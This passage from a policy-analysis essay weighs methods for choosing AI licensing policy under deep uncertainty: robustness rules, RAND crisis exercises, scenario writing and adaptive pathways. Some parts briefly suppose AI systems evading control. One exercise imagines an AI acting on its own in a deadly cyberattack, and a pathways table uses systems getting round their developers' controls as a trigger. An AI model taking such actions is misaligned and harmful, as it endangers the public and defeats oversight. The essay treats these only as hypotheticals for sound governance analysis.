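*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies design AI rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Its framework builds on scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues and, according to Xavier, has not been tested empirically. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AI governance researchers to simulation models and methods such as robust decision making (RDM).

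Some tests of this kind already exist under other names. Gan compares pacing rules under ten sets of assumptions, in a small stress test that shows how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep two promises at once. An RDM study would cover thousands of combinations of assumptions and use more than one model. The published models of races and pauses are fairly simple, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. But they leave out most of what licensing would affect, including market concentration and misuse, and researchers would have to add these before running the tests.

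### Exercises with people instead of models

Until someone builds such a model, a government can test its plans in exercises with experienced people. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. Each exercise takes about two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 participants typically play the US president's senior security advisers. They recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then learn how the crisis has developed and recommend what to do next.

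*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one crisis scenario, in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China was behind the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should act to deter China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Participants wanted an international coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks if an AI system was acting on its own.

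The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so the right response to one attacker would be a serious mistake with another. Officials would have to deal with this reversal within days, so participants wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for measures that would help in every case, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

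A later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on licensing. It covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on a few judgments, including whether it is more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the groups that might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whichever approach is better.

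These exercises are a good way to find out what officials would need to know and which of their options conflict. They can't show that a response would work, because the organisers write the crisis in advance instead of calculating the effects of what participants recommend. RAND also kept the crisis much the same across the ten runs and changed the participants, whereas analysts using RDM test the same policy against many futures. The results therefore tell us how far informed people agree about one crisis. That agreement also depends on who takes part, and 33 of the 50 participants in the four earlier runs were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

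Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants might, for example, be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing groups with and without that ability would come closer to testing a policy, but it would still measure decisions rather than outcomes.

### Writing out the future in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project has a test called *scenario scrutiny*, which takes fewer resources because it needs only a writer. The project asks people who propose an AI policy to write a plausible scenario in which a government adopts it and the world is better as a result. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives.

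The test exposes plans that stop too early. Someone who wants the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence has to say what the country would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy faster growth until China catches up, and these choices lead to very different worlds. The test also exposes proposals that sound good but have little content. "Democratic, multinational development" may turn out to have no specific meaning when the person proposing it has to say who decides what.

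The AI Futures Project changed its own plan after writing it out as a story. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. While writing, it realised that the countries would need ways to check each other's compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and gave that work a higher priority in its recommendations for the present. The group later produced a much fuller scenario about delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, who directs the group, has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

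Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two good objections. The first was that political leaders often act on ego or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be unrealistic. The project replied that a plan can depend on a leader acting irrationally, but its supporters should then explain why the leader would be irrational in the way the plan requires. The second objection was that these stories tend to assume someone has the authority to pause development or enforce an agreement. A policy can then pass the test because its author imagined a regulator with powers no real one has.

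The group accepts that passing the test doesn't make a policy good. A detailed story can make its author overconfident, and events that are easy to imagine seem more likely than they are. The test is also too easy for policies that may help in one scenario and harm in another. To pass, licensing needs only one plausible story about a system that is hard to control, which its supporters can write.

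It would be more useful to write two stories, one in which the government is glad it adopted the policy and one in which it regrets it. In the second story for licensing, two companies get licences, their systems turn out to be easy to control, and most hospitals end up depending on the same model. A flaw in that model then shuts down hundreds of hospitals at once, and the regulator responds by making licences even harder to get. Comparing how much must be assumed for each story might reveal, in an afternoon, the main way the policy could go from helping to harming, though it won't give a probability.

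### When every run shares the same mistake

Computer models can cause a different kind of overconfidence. If the modelers assume that attackers can't train their own AI, the model will overstate the benefits of licensing in all 1,000 futures, and the number of runs will make the result look more reliable than it is.

RAND's researchers had a similar argument about their combat models in 1982, when Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands and a British fleet was on its way. Everyone knew which forces would be involved, so sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions.

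A model can show what follows from an assumption without showing whether the assumption is true. If licensing fails in the model whenever outsiders catch up within six months, officials know they need to find out from other evidence how long outsiders will take. But this works only for the assumptions that analysts vary, because those built into the model's structure affect every run.

They can reduce that problem by using several models. The race models differ on whether rivals speed up or slow down when one developer holds back, so analysts could run a policy through both kinds and treat the choice of model as another uncertainty. Lempert describes a related approach for an imaginary town considering development beside a clean lake. Three groups in the town have different values and different beliefs about how the world works. The analysts find good policies for each group, test them from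 the other groups' points of view, and look for compromises. One group disliked the first set of policies, so the analysts added a new option, a constant limit on pollution that stays in place until development becomes cleaner.

Analysts could do the same with the disagreement between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology". Proponents of each view would help build a model of the world as they see it, and analysts would test every policy in both. A policy that did acceptably well in both models would have much stronger support than one tested in only one model, however many runs it passed.

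Checking models against the past will be harder for AI than for climate policy. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of data, but general-purpose AI has existed for only a few years and has not yet caused a catastrophe to test a model against. Adding more models also won't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Exercises may help, because a participant can suggest a move that the modellers left out.

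### Whether choosing the futures amounts to a forecast

RDM is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but analysts still have to decide which futures to include, and that choice can change the result substantially. If one analyst using the small model of restriction spreads the futures evenly over every benefit from 0 to 70 and every level of enforcement from 0 to 100%, restriction does net harm in 79% of them. A second analyst considers gradual progress implausible and expects reasonably good enforcement, so includes only benefits from 30 to 70 and enforcement of at least 50%. Restriction does net harm in only 29% of those futures. Both analysts tested the same policy with the same model, so either percentage could mislead if reported without the range of futures used.

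Scenarios written by experts have the same problem. GO-Science built its original set from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, but selecting them still required judgments about which combinations were plausible and informative enough to include.

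The best reply is that the result that matters is the boundary between help and harm, not the share of failures. Both analysts would find that restriction does net harm when eB is below 30, however many futures they tested on each side of that boundary. They can publish the boundary and let readers decide which side they expect to be on. It also helps to choose varied futures, as Robalino and Lempert did, and to include some that each party to the dispute considers likely. Including an unlikely future is less risky than leaving one out, because readers can discount its result but can't take account of a result that nobody calculated.

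Analysts can also work out how likely the bad conditions would have to be before the policy stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the licensing rule loses 20 points on average in the futures where outsiders catch up quickly and systems are easy to control, and gains 10 on average in the rest. If q is the chance of the bad conditions, the expected result is 10(1 − q) − 20q, which is positive when q is below one-third. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 30% can therefore both support the rule. The averages depend on which futures were included, so analysts should change the ranges and see how far the one-third threshold moves.

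## Choosing a policy when probabilities are disputed

If a policy is worthwhile only when the chance of bad conditions is below one-third, two people who put that chance at 10% and 60% will disagree about the policy, but a government still has to choose. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making this choice. The best-known rules lead to four different policies when applied to the invented payoff table, where G is gradual progress, M is widespread misuse and L is systems that are hard to control.

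| Policy | G | M | L | Expected value, equal weights | Expected value, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −30 | +15 | +40 | 8.3 | −7 | −30 | 60 |
| Open | +30 | −10 | −50 | −10 | 6 | −50 | 90 |
| Build capacity | −5 | +10 | +10 | 5 | 1 | −5 | 35 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

*Expected value* is the average payoff, weighted by each scenario's probability. Restrict has the highest expected value if the scenarios are equally likely, and Open does if G has a probability of 0.6. *Maximin* means choosing the policy with the best worst case, which is Do nothing. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is Build capacity.

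An official who already favours a policy can therefore find a respectable rule to support it. To judge the choice of rule, we need to know how each rule can go wrong.

### Expected value depends on the weights

If an analyst gives scenarios equal weights because nobody knows which is likelier, the choice of policy can depend on how the scenarios are divided. Suppose the analyst splits gradual progress into three scenarios, which differ in how many jobs AI replaces but have the same payoffs. There are now five columns with a weight of 0.2 each, so gradual progress has a total weight of 0.6, and the choice moves from Restrict to Open without any new evidence about AI.

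Stating the probabilities openly avoids this problem, though small changes in them can still matter. Leave out M, and let q be the chance of L. The expected values are then:

- Restrict: −30(1 − q) + 40q = −30 + 70q
- Open: 30(1 − q) − 50q = 30 − 80q
- Build capacity: −5(1 − q) + 10q = −5 + 15q

Build capacity beats Open when q is above 0.37 (35/95) and beats Restrict when q is below 0.45 (25/55), so it is the best choice only between those values. An official who is confident that q is 0.2 would lose 16 points by choosing Build capacity as a hedge, because Open is worth +14 and Build capacity is worth −2.

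Disagreement can itself be a reason to hedge. If one adviser puts the probability at 20% and another at 60%, an official who trusts them equally might use 40%. At that probability, the Build capacity policy is worth +1, while the policies the advisers recommend, Open and Restrict, are each worth −2.

The philosopher John Broome recommends this kind of best guess for climate policy, telling governments to "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) quote this advice in *Tough enough* and explain that many planners reject it because a policy that is best at one probability may be disastrous at others that the evidence doesn't rule out. For example, an official who guesses 30% would choose Open, which is worth +6 at that probability but −18 if the right figure is 60%.

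### Maximin depends on one cell in each row

If Build capacity scored +1,000 in both M and L, maximin would still favour Do nothing, because of the −5 in G.

Do nothing also has an unfair advantage under maximin, because the table measures every policy's effects relative to doing nothing. Suppose the table instead showed how well the world does overall, and that the scores without a new policy were +50 in G, −20 in M and −100 in L. Adding each score to its column gives worst cases of −60 for Restrict, −90 for Build capacity, −100 for Do nothing and −150 for Open. Maximin now favours Restrict, although no policy's effects have changed. The rankings by expected value and regret stay the same, because every policy in a column gains or loses the same amount.

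The choice can change again if someone adds a scenario. Suppose that in a fourth scenario, a government uses licensing to take permanent control of AI, and Restrict scores −120 in total. If the other policies' worst cases stay the same, maximin now selects Build capacity, however unlikely the new scenario is. Both sides of the AI debate can describe a future bad enough to change the choice, so using maximin mostly shifts their disagreement to which scenarios to include.

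In the original table, Do nothing never has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities. It beats Build capacity only if G is at least two-thirds likely, but then Open beats them both. If effects grow in proportion to effort, a mix of 85% Build capacity and 15% Open would beat doing nothing in every scenario, by 0.25 in G, 7 in M and 1 in L. Do nothing wins under maximin only because the table leaves out this mix.

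### Regret depends on options nobody would choose

Suppose someone proposes "subsidised release", in which the government pays companies to publish their most powerful models. It scores +38 in G and −100 in both M and L. Its largest regret is 140, so it would not be chosen under minimax regret, but it raises the best possible score in G from 30 to 38. This increases Build capacity's largest regret from 35 to 43. Do nothing's regret in G also rises, to 38, but its largest regret is still 40, in L. Do nothing therefore becomes the minimax regret choice.

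Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a candidate who can't win changes the winner. They consider it a serious fault in policy analysis, because analysts can divide one policy into as many versions as they like. A lobbyist could also exploit it by adding an extreme proposal to the list.

Robust Decision Making (RDM) has the same problem if analysts define failure as regret above a limit. With a limit of 36, Build capacity passes in all three scenarios, but adding subsidised release to the options makes Build capacity fail in G.

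RDM's developers defend regret on the grounds that officials want to avoid choices that will later look foolish compared with the alternatives. Regret also leaves out harm that nobody could have prevented. If L is terrible under every policy, an official who looks only at total outcomes may learn little from it, while regret still measures how much the choice matters. Despite these advantages, analysts who use regret should limit the list to options that somebody would seriously adopt, and check whether removing any losing option changes the winner.

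### Good enough in as many futures as possible

*Satisficing* means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people examine options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. Planners who use RDM usually compare all the options at once and prefer the one that is good enough in the widest range of futures. *What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this *robust satisficing* and proposes it as an alternative to maximising expected value.

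The result depends on what counts as good enough:

| Lowest acceptable score | Restrict | Open | Build capacity | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 scenarios | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| +10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| +15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold makes most sense when it represents a real limit. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, give the example of a city that must not run out of water. If the worry is overspending on pipes and reservoirs, they suggest measuring regret instead. Gan's pacing model has two thresholds that represent real limits, a ceiling on monthly hazard and a maximum delay.

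Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to a limit on regret, partly because adding a losing option can't change which policies meet it. They also point out that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nobody could stop it.

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* also uses a threshold, but starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before the policy falls below the threshold. In the small model of licensing, restriction scores eB − 30, where B is its benefit at full effectiveness and e is the share that enforcement achieves. Suppose the estimates are B = 70 and e = 0.9, and the score must be at least zero. If both true values are lower than their estimates by a fraction h, restriction still passes as long as 63(1 − h)² is at least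 30, so it can tolerate an error of about 31%. If the estimate of B is 45 instead, restriction can tolerate an error of only about 14%.

Critics such as the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich object that info-gap explores only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison for the same reason, and add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every input. The first criticism is particularly serious for AI. Someone who believes AI is a normal technology might put B at zero, and would learn nothing from a tolerance of 31% around 70. Supporters of licensing can still use info-gap to see how much of their optimism must be justified for the policy to succeed.

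### Working with a range of probabilities

An official could use every probability that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. Philosophers call these *imprecise probabilities*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it calls an outcome "likely", which it defines as a range of probabilities.

Suppose, with only G and L possible, that the evidence allows any q from 0.2 to 0.6. Several rules then compete:

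| Which policies the rule allows | Result |
|---|---|
| The best at every probability in the range | None |
| The best at some probability in the range | Restrict, Open, Build capacity |
| Any policy, unless one other policy is better throughout the range | All four |
| The one with the best worst expected value | Do nothing |
| The one with the best average of its lowest and highest expected values | Build capacity |

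The first three rules give little guidance when the disagreement is this wide. The last two always produce an answer, but they use only the ends of the range, so a forecaster with an extreme view can decide the result. For example, if the lowest plausible q rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the fourth rule's choice changes from Do nothing to Build capacity.

To give the middle of the range some influence, we can measure the share of the range over which each policy is best. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, Restrict is best over 55% of the range, Open over 37% and Build capacity over about 8%. The *domain criterion*, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, chooses the policy with the largest share, which here is Restrict. If we instead measure the share over which each policy has an expected value of at least +1, Build capacity leads with 60%, followed by Restrict with 56%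 and Open with 36%.

Mogensen and Thorstad treat each probability as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes only for the policy that does best under it, so similar policies can split the vote. If officials drafted two versions of Restrict, and each was best for half of the probabilities that make up Restrict's 55%, each would get 27.5% and Open would win with 37%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. This avoids the split, since most voters who accept one version would accept the other. But Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods might work even better, without needing a threshold.

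### Whether robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities

Counting how much of a range supports a policy looks a lot like treating every part of the range as equally likely. If every q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5, and we could choose Restrict, the policy with the highest expected value at 0.5. Robust satisficing would then be the same as maximizing expected value with a cruder measure of success. In 1972, a group of operations researchers acknowledged that their own robustness measure gives the same answer as expected value with equal weights if every acceptable outcome counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0.

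Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible solution. The evidence about AI may be so incomplete that no single probability is correct, and the whole range is the most accurate description of what we should believe. In that case, the share of the range that supports a policy isn't the chance that the policy is right, because no value in the range is the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this argument will persuade people, and RDM's developers undermine it by calling probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

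The reply doesn't work at all for counting scenarios, because only one future will happen. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) notes that RDM assumes the way analysts generate futures won't affect the result, as long as the futures are evenly spread over a wide enough range. Several researchers have shown that this assumption can be false.

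Mogensen and Thorstad argue that we lack the record of good results needed to defend robust satisficing even modestly, as a shortcut that works well in practice. The long-term policies in question are too recent to have such a record, and if we knew which methods worked over such periods, we would not be so uncertain. They conclude that the rule has to be justified by its own appeal as a principle, and they leave open whether it can be.

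### How often the rules disagree

McPhail and colleagues compared ten rules on three water-management problems by counting how often each pair of rules agreed on which of two options was better. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89% to 98% of pairs of options for flooding and irrigation at Lake Como in Italy and for flood damage and deaths on a simulated Dutch river. For Adelaide's water supply, they agreed on only 46%.

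In Adelaide, many options did not meet demand in any year under the worst scenario, so maximin ranked them as equal. Much of the disagreement therefore came from these ties rather than from the two rules ranking options in opposite orders. Minimax regret and a simple average over all scenarios agreed on at least 89% of pairs in every case.

The rules gave similar results for the water plans, but this is weak evidence that they would do so for AI licensing. McPhail and colleagues explain that the rules diverge when the better option changes from one scenario to the next, as it does with policies that help in one scenario and harm in another. The rules differ little when one option is better than another in every scenario.

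In *How robust is a robust policy*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) compared five robustness measures on a plan for Europe's move to sustainable energy and recommended using several. They found it particularly useful to report a policy's average result separately from how much its results vary. This would also help with AI policy. With equal weights, Restrict's average is only 3.3 points higher than Build capacity's, but its scores span 70 points, compared with 15 for Build capacity.

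### Do AI risk probabilities mean anything?

All these rules would matter less if we had reliable probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that we don't have them for human extinction caused by AI, and probably won't. They contrast AI with asteroids. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur. Forecasters have nothing similar for losing control of a superintelligence, because animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are too different to base estimates on.

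That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. The estimates are now four years old, but the argument here depends more on their spread than on their size.

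A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to trust on very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better.

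Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people can reasonably give probabilities for one-off events, but they object to governments using such numbers to justify restrictions. They think a state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who wants to ban open-weight models, they say, has to offer more than a guess.

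Bayesians usually reply that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every choice implies some weighting of the scenarios. If only G and L are possible, Open has a higher expected value than Restrict when q is below 0.4. An official who chooses Open over Restrict while refusing to discuss probabilities is acting as if the chance of L is below 40%, and it would be better to say so. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends using probability forecasts in policy, arguing that they let us see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good argument for forecasts of the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't solve the problem they raise about rare events.

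The Bayesian reply is right that a choice implies something about the official's probabilities, but the implication is often quite weak. Choosing Open commits the official only to a probability below 40%, not to a specific figure such as 3% or 0.38%. The calculation shows what the official would have to believe to justify that choice, but the evidence for the belief has to come from elsewhere.

Two readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised further problems. The first pointed out that if we can't trust estimates that the risk is high, we can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and this reader wanted them to help if the risk is high too. In the payoff table, the first condition rules out Restrict and, narrowly, Build capacity, and the second rules out Open. Only Do nothing is never harmful,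 but it doesn't help in any scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who accepts the principle could also include it in an expected-value calculation by adding a penalty to Restrict in every column.

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it, so a single estimate such as 10% is little help in judging a particular policy. An official needs to know how much the policy would change that chance. For example, a high risk is not a reason to require licensing if licensing can't reduce it.

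### When the disagreement changes the decision

A dispute over probabilities matters if the estimates fall on both sides of the point where the best policy changes. That point depends on the stakes. Restrict does 60 points worse than Open in G and 90 points better in L, so it has the higher expected value when q is above 60/(60 + 90), or 40%. If its advantage in L is larger, a smaller probability is enough:

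| Restrict's advantage over Open in L | Restrict is better if the chance of L is above |
|---|---|
| 90, as in the payoff table | 40% |
| 900 | 6.3% |
| 9,000 | 0.66% |
| 90,000 | 0.07% |

Suppose, for illustration, that the tournament's extinction estimates were the chances of L. The AI experts' median was 3% and the other forecasters' was 0.38%. With the original stakes, Open is the better choice at both medians, so the disagreement makes no difference. If Restrict's advantage in L is 9,000, Restrict is better at the experts' median but Open is still better at the other forecasters'. At 90,000, Restrict is better at both. The disagreement is then mainly about how bad the outcome would be, and whether to count future generations could matter more than any forecast.

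If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any finite sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. An official who finds that conclusion absurd should state a finite limit on the loss, because that limit effectively determines the policy.

The dispute matters less when the possible loss from a policy is small. Build capacity loses 5 in G and gains 10 in L, so it beats doing nothing if the chance of L is above 5/(5 + 10), or 33%. If better design cut the loss to 1, the break-even chance would fall to 9%, and with a loss of 0.1 it would be 1%. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several measures as likely to help whatever AI becomes, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents. People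 with very different estimates could support these if the losses are as small as the essay assumes. If the estimates still fall on both sides of the break-even point, it may be worth learning more before choosing.

Sometimes the dispute is really about the payoffs. If restriction makes catastrophic risks worse, as the same essay argues it might, Restrict could score −10 in L instead of +40. It would then be worse than Build capacity in both G and L, however likely each is. Settling the dispute would require evidence about whether licensing helps contain a hard-to-control system, not better estimates of how likely such a system is.

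## Planning in advance when to change course

People who disagree about how likely hard-to-control AI is may agree on what evidence would change their minds. An adaptive policy can start with measures that both sides tolerate and change course when that evidence appears. Water planners have the most experience with such plans. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) describes their best-known method, in which a planner commits to short-term actions and a framework for choosing later ones.

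### From failure points to triggers

The method began in the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios in 2006 forced officials to update every plan that relied on the old ones. Planners therefore started to ask first how far the sea could rise before a particular wall or barrier became inadequate, and then used the scenarios to estimate when that might happen. With this approach, if a wall can handle a one-metre rise, a new forecast changes only the date by which someone has to replace it.

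The steps are:

1. Define what counts as adequate, with a number if possible.
2. For each policy, find the conditions under which it stops being adequate. Planners call this its *adaptation tipping point*.
3. List the policies that could take over at that point, and find their tipping points too.
4. Map the possible sequences, and mark the moves that are expensive or impossible.
5. Choose first steps that are useful now and keep the better sequences available.
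6. For each later move, choose a signpost to watch and a trigger that leaves enough time to prepare.

The result looks like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where a government can change to another line. A rough version for the policies in the invented payoff table might be:

| Policy in force | When to leave it | Next move | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
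| Build capacity | Systems get round their developers' controls in realistic tests | Restrict | Legal powers, inspectors and an agreed test |
| Build capacity | Tests keep finding little, and defenders adopt AI as fast as attackers | Open | Help for hospitals and other weak defenders |
| Restrict | Outsiders match the licensed models within six months | End licensing and strengthen defences | An expiry clause, and defences already under way |
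| Open | Harm from misuse passes a set limit | Limit the most dangerous skills in new models | A way to test for those skills before release |

A government can switch from Build capacity to either of the other policies. Open is a poor first step for anyone who might later want to restrict, because nobody can recall published weights.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave at least the time needed to prepare the next policy before the tipping point. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect only after 18 months. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when its score on some test reaches 100, and the score doubles every six months. The score would double three times in 18 months, so the trigger has to be a score of 12.5, when the danger still looks remote. If the score then starts to double every four months, it reaches 100 in only a year and the law takes effect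 six months late.

### What happened to the Thames plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, is a well-documented example. The estuary's flood defences protect about 1.4 million people. They include the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates in east London that keeps storm tides out of the city, and walls further upstream that hold back ordinary high tides.

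The planners first considered an extreme case in which the highest water levels rose by 4.2 metres by 2100. They later revised that figure, but their first steps stayed the same because all their pathways began with maintaining and raising existing walls, and diverged only after the sea had risen by more than 50 centimetres. Raising the walls would be worthwhile in almost any climate, and it gave the agency decades to learn before it had to choose a new barrier.

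The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. It checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The first full update appeared in 2023. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current dates.

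| Step | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

Most of what the Environment Agency learned in ten years was about its own forecasts and how long construction takes. It moved the dates for those reasons, not because the sea had reached a trigger. According to the monitoring review in the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the sea at Southend rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, close to what the original plan assumed. But the agency had adopted a higher projection for future sea levels and a higher estimate of today's ordinary high tides, and both were reasons to raise the upstream walls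 sooner. It brought forward the choice of barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval.

One indicator did fall below its target of 98%. The share of walls and embankments in the required condition dropped from 98.6% to 97.5%, and the agency promised to prioritise repairing the rest. But it maintains only 12% of these defences, or 39% by length. In London it can repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work, and a trigger is of little use if the organisation monitoring it can't act.

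The barrier's closures show that an obvious signpost can mislead. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave staff too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. There were 50 closures in 2013–14, but only two other years had more than 10, and the review found no statistically significant upward trend. Anyone watching only the closures might have been alarmed in 2014 and reassured a year later. The agency instead bases its deadlines on the projected height of ordinary spring tides, which changes more steadily.

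The reviews have run late. The agency expected to publish the updated plan in 2022 but published it in April 2023. It expected to publish the next monitoring review in 2025, but a summary came out in August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page. A delay of a year hardly matters when the sea rises by a few millimetres in that time, but it could matter a great deal for AI.

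The Netherlands reviews its flood and water plan, the Delta Programme, every six years. The latest review called for a much bigger change of course. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the commissioner in charge, Co Verdaas, told the government in September that it should at least double its spending on water, from about 1% of GDP to 2%, and start preparing now to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam. The review can recommend this, but the government still has to find the money.

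### When adapting pays

Adapting works only if the signal is accurate enough and arrives early enough, and we can use the invented payoff table to work out how accurate and how early it must be. This example leaves out widespread misuse and assumes that gradual progress (G) and hard-to-control systems (L) are equally likely. The government starts with Build capacity, which scores −5 in G and +10 in L, an average of 2.5. When it later gets a signal, it switches to Open if the signal points to G or to Restrict if it points to L.

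Let q now stand for the chance that the signal is right. A correct switch earns 30 in G or 40 in L, which averages 35. A wrong one means restricting in G, at −30, or opening up in L, at −50, which averages −40. The expected value of the switch is therefore 35q − 40(1 − q), or 75q − 40. Because the switch comes late, it has only a fraction f of its full effect, good or bad. The government keeps the capacity it has built, so the expected result is

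2.5 + f(75q − 40)

Restricting at once averages 5, the best of any single policy at these odds. The table shows when adapting does better.

| Share of the payoff that survives the delay | Signal right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 60% | 5.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 19 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |

If 60% of the payoff survives, the signal must be right at least 59% of the time. If the signal is right 70% of the time, at least 20% of the payoff must survive. If the signal is right less than 53% of the time, the government would do better to ignore it and stay with Build capacity.

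This comparison slightly favors adapting, because a government that restricts at once could also build capacity. If the two scores can be added, that government would score 7.5. For adapting to beat that, the signal must be right 64% of the time if 60% of the payoff remains, or 40% of the payoff must remain if the signal is right 70% of the time.

Waiting usually makes the signal more accurate but leaves less of the payoff. Suppose a government gets 10.4 if it acts early, when the signal is right 65% of the time and 90% of the payoff remains. It gets 14.5 if it waits until those figures are 80% and 60%, but only 8.8 if it waits until they are 95% and 20%. In this example, waiting for near-certainty is worse than acting early on a weaker signal.

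The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. Opening up in L is the worst error in the table, so a government with a poor signal can use the signal only to decide whether to restrict, and otherwise stay with Build capacity. The expected result is then 2.5 + f(35q − 15), and this is the better plan whenever the signal is right less than 62.5% of the time.

People who are already confident have less reason to wait. Someone who gives L only a 20% chance expects 14 from opening up at once. If 60% of the payoff remains after waiting, then waiting for a signal, even one that is right 90% of the time, would bring only about 13.

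### Which signposts separate the AI scenarios

A signpost is informative only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. If an event has a 90% chance in both scenarios, seeing it happen doesn't help us tell which one we are in. If it has a 60% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other, seeing it multiplies the odds of the first scenario by six, which would take an undecided person from 50% to 86% confidence in it.

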